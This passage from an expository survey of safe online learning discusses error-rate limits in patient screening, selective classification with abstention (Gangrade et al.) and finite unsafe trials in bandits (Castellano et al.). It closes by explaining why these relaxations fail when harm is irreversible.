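Fewer patients can go untested in this model than this rate suggests. The model limits the length of the weight and feature vectors to 1, so even the clearest case has a 27 per cent chance of being misclassified. To keep the overall misclassification rate at 5 per cent, the baseline must test at least 81 per cent of patients. SCOUT's allowances for error are also so wide that, for two features spread evenly over a disc and α = δ = 0.05, its formulas require testing all of the first 100 million patients. In simulations, a simplified version started far below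 the permitted error rate, approached it gradually and never exceeded it.

A limit on the running share of errors also lets a learner with a good record make many errors in a row. After 1,000 patients without an error, the hospital could misclassify the next 52 and still be within 5 per cent. A missed illness and an unnecessary quarantine count equally as errors, although Baharav and colleagues suggest that an extension could limit them separately. A limit on the error rate suits screening when a later visit can correct a wrong result and the errors don't fall repeatedly on the same people.

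*Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) sets no error rate in advance. The learner has a finite set of classifiers, which may also abstain, and is measured against the one that abstains least often among those that make no mistakes. As in the hospital case, the learner receives the true label only when it abstains. One example is a smart speaker that sends difficult requests to a more accurate model on a server.

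The basic method discards every classifier it has seen make a mistake. If the remaining classifiers agree, it follows them. If not, it abstains with probability p and otherwise picks a label that one of them gives. It makes at most about pT random abstentions in T rounds, and these expose a bad classifier after it has made roughly 1/p mistakes. If we ignore logarithms and the number of classifiers, a learner can therefore have T^μ mistakes and T^(1−μ) extra abstentions for any μ between 0 and 1. In a million rounds, that could be 1,000 of each, or 100 mistakes and 10,000 extra abstentions.

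Gangrade and colleagues prove that this trade-off between extra abstentions and mistakes is the best possible. Suppose two classifiers differ in only one situation, where one abstains and the other predicts. The prediction is always right in a first world and occasionally wrong in a second. A learner that seldom abstains in that situation will probably never see an error, so it behaves the same way in both worlds. By their formula, a learner that makes 1,000 extra abstentions over a million rounds in the first world must expect at least 134 mistakes in some version of the second.

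The number of classifiers also affects the bounds. For 1,000 classifiers and a million rounds, the bounds allow about 310,000 mistakes and as many extra abstentions if an adversary chooses the situations, but about 48,000 of each if the rounds are independent. Gangrade and colleagues don't know whether the larger figure is unavoidable. In their experiments, all 600 classifiers made mistakes, so they had to discard classifiers less strictly than the theory requires.

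Errors on a smart speaker do little harm, and a user can repeat the request. Where errors do serious harm, this guarantee is weaker than a mistake budget, because the number of mistakes grows with the length of the run and the learner never detects most of them.

### A finite number of unsafe trials

Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Learning to be safe, in finite time*, require only that the learner eventually stop using unsafe actions. The learner chooses among N machines, and each use either succeeds or fails. The handicap is the number of times the learner uses an unsafe machine, whether or not those uses fail.

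If only a machine that never fails counts as safe, the learner can discard each machine at its first failure without ever discarding a safe one. A machine that works with probability μₙ lasts 1/(1−μₙ) uses on average, so one that fails once in a thousand uses lasts an average of 1,000. The expected handicap stays below a fixed number no matter how long the run is.

A more tolerant standard calls a machine unsafe if its success rate is at most μ. The learner then compares how well the rates μ and μ+ε explain each machine's record, and discards the machine once μ is 1/α times as likely. It eventually discards every unsafe machine, and it keeps each machine with a success rate of at least μ+ε with probability at least 1−α. With M unsafe machines, the expected handicap is at most

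M · (1 + ln(1/α)/D),

where D measures how easily one can distinguish the two rates. For μ = 0.9, ε = 0.05 and α = 0.1, that is about 112 uses of each unsafe machine. For μ = 0.999 and ε = 0.0005, it is about 11,900. If a machine is exactly at the limit, the bound corresponds to 11 or 12 actual failures in both cases.

Castellano and colleagues acknowledge that detecting unsafe machines requires unsafe actions. Their approach suits equipment whose failures spoil a batch or stop a production line, when a dozen failures per machine is tolerable. The total number of failures grows with the number of unsafe machines because trying one machine gives no information about the others.

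### Harm that cannot be undone

All these relaxations help so much because the learner can learn from the harm it causes, as the pharmacy does when it dispenses everything. The robot outside the cold store can likewise enter and see whether the door locks. If it is allowed one mistake, it can do this in the first round. But if the door locks, the robot is trapped inside and can't use the correct rule it has just learned.

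The other guarantees are also poorly suited to irreversible failures. A limit on the total or the share of violations becomes easier to meet as safe rounds accumulate, but after an irreversible failure there may be no more safe rounds. The test that discards a machine at its first failure is no use if that failure destroys the factory. Small violations are acceptable only if they do little harm, and death or permanent damage is no less severe when the limit is exceeded only slightly.

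For such harms, the tolerance has to be a probability that covers the whole run, as δ already does in per-round safety. This saves far less than permitting one mistake. A 5 per cent tolerance removed only 5 per cent of the pharmacy's expected referrals, whereas one permitted mistake removes them all.

A single problem can contain both kinds of harm. In a drug trial, the doctor could limit total nausea and require per-round safety only for liver failure. The learner would then have to be certain only about the rules for liver failure, which may form a much smaller class than the rules for all side effects together.
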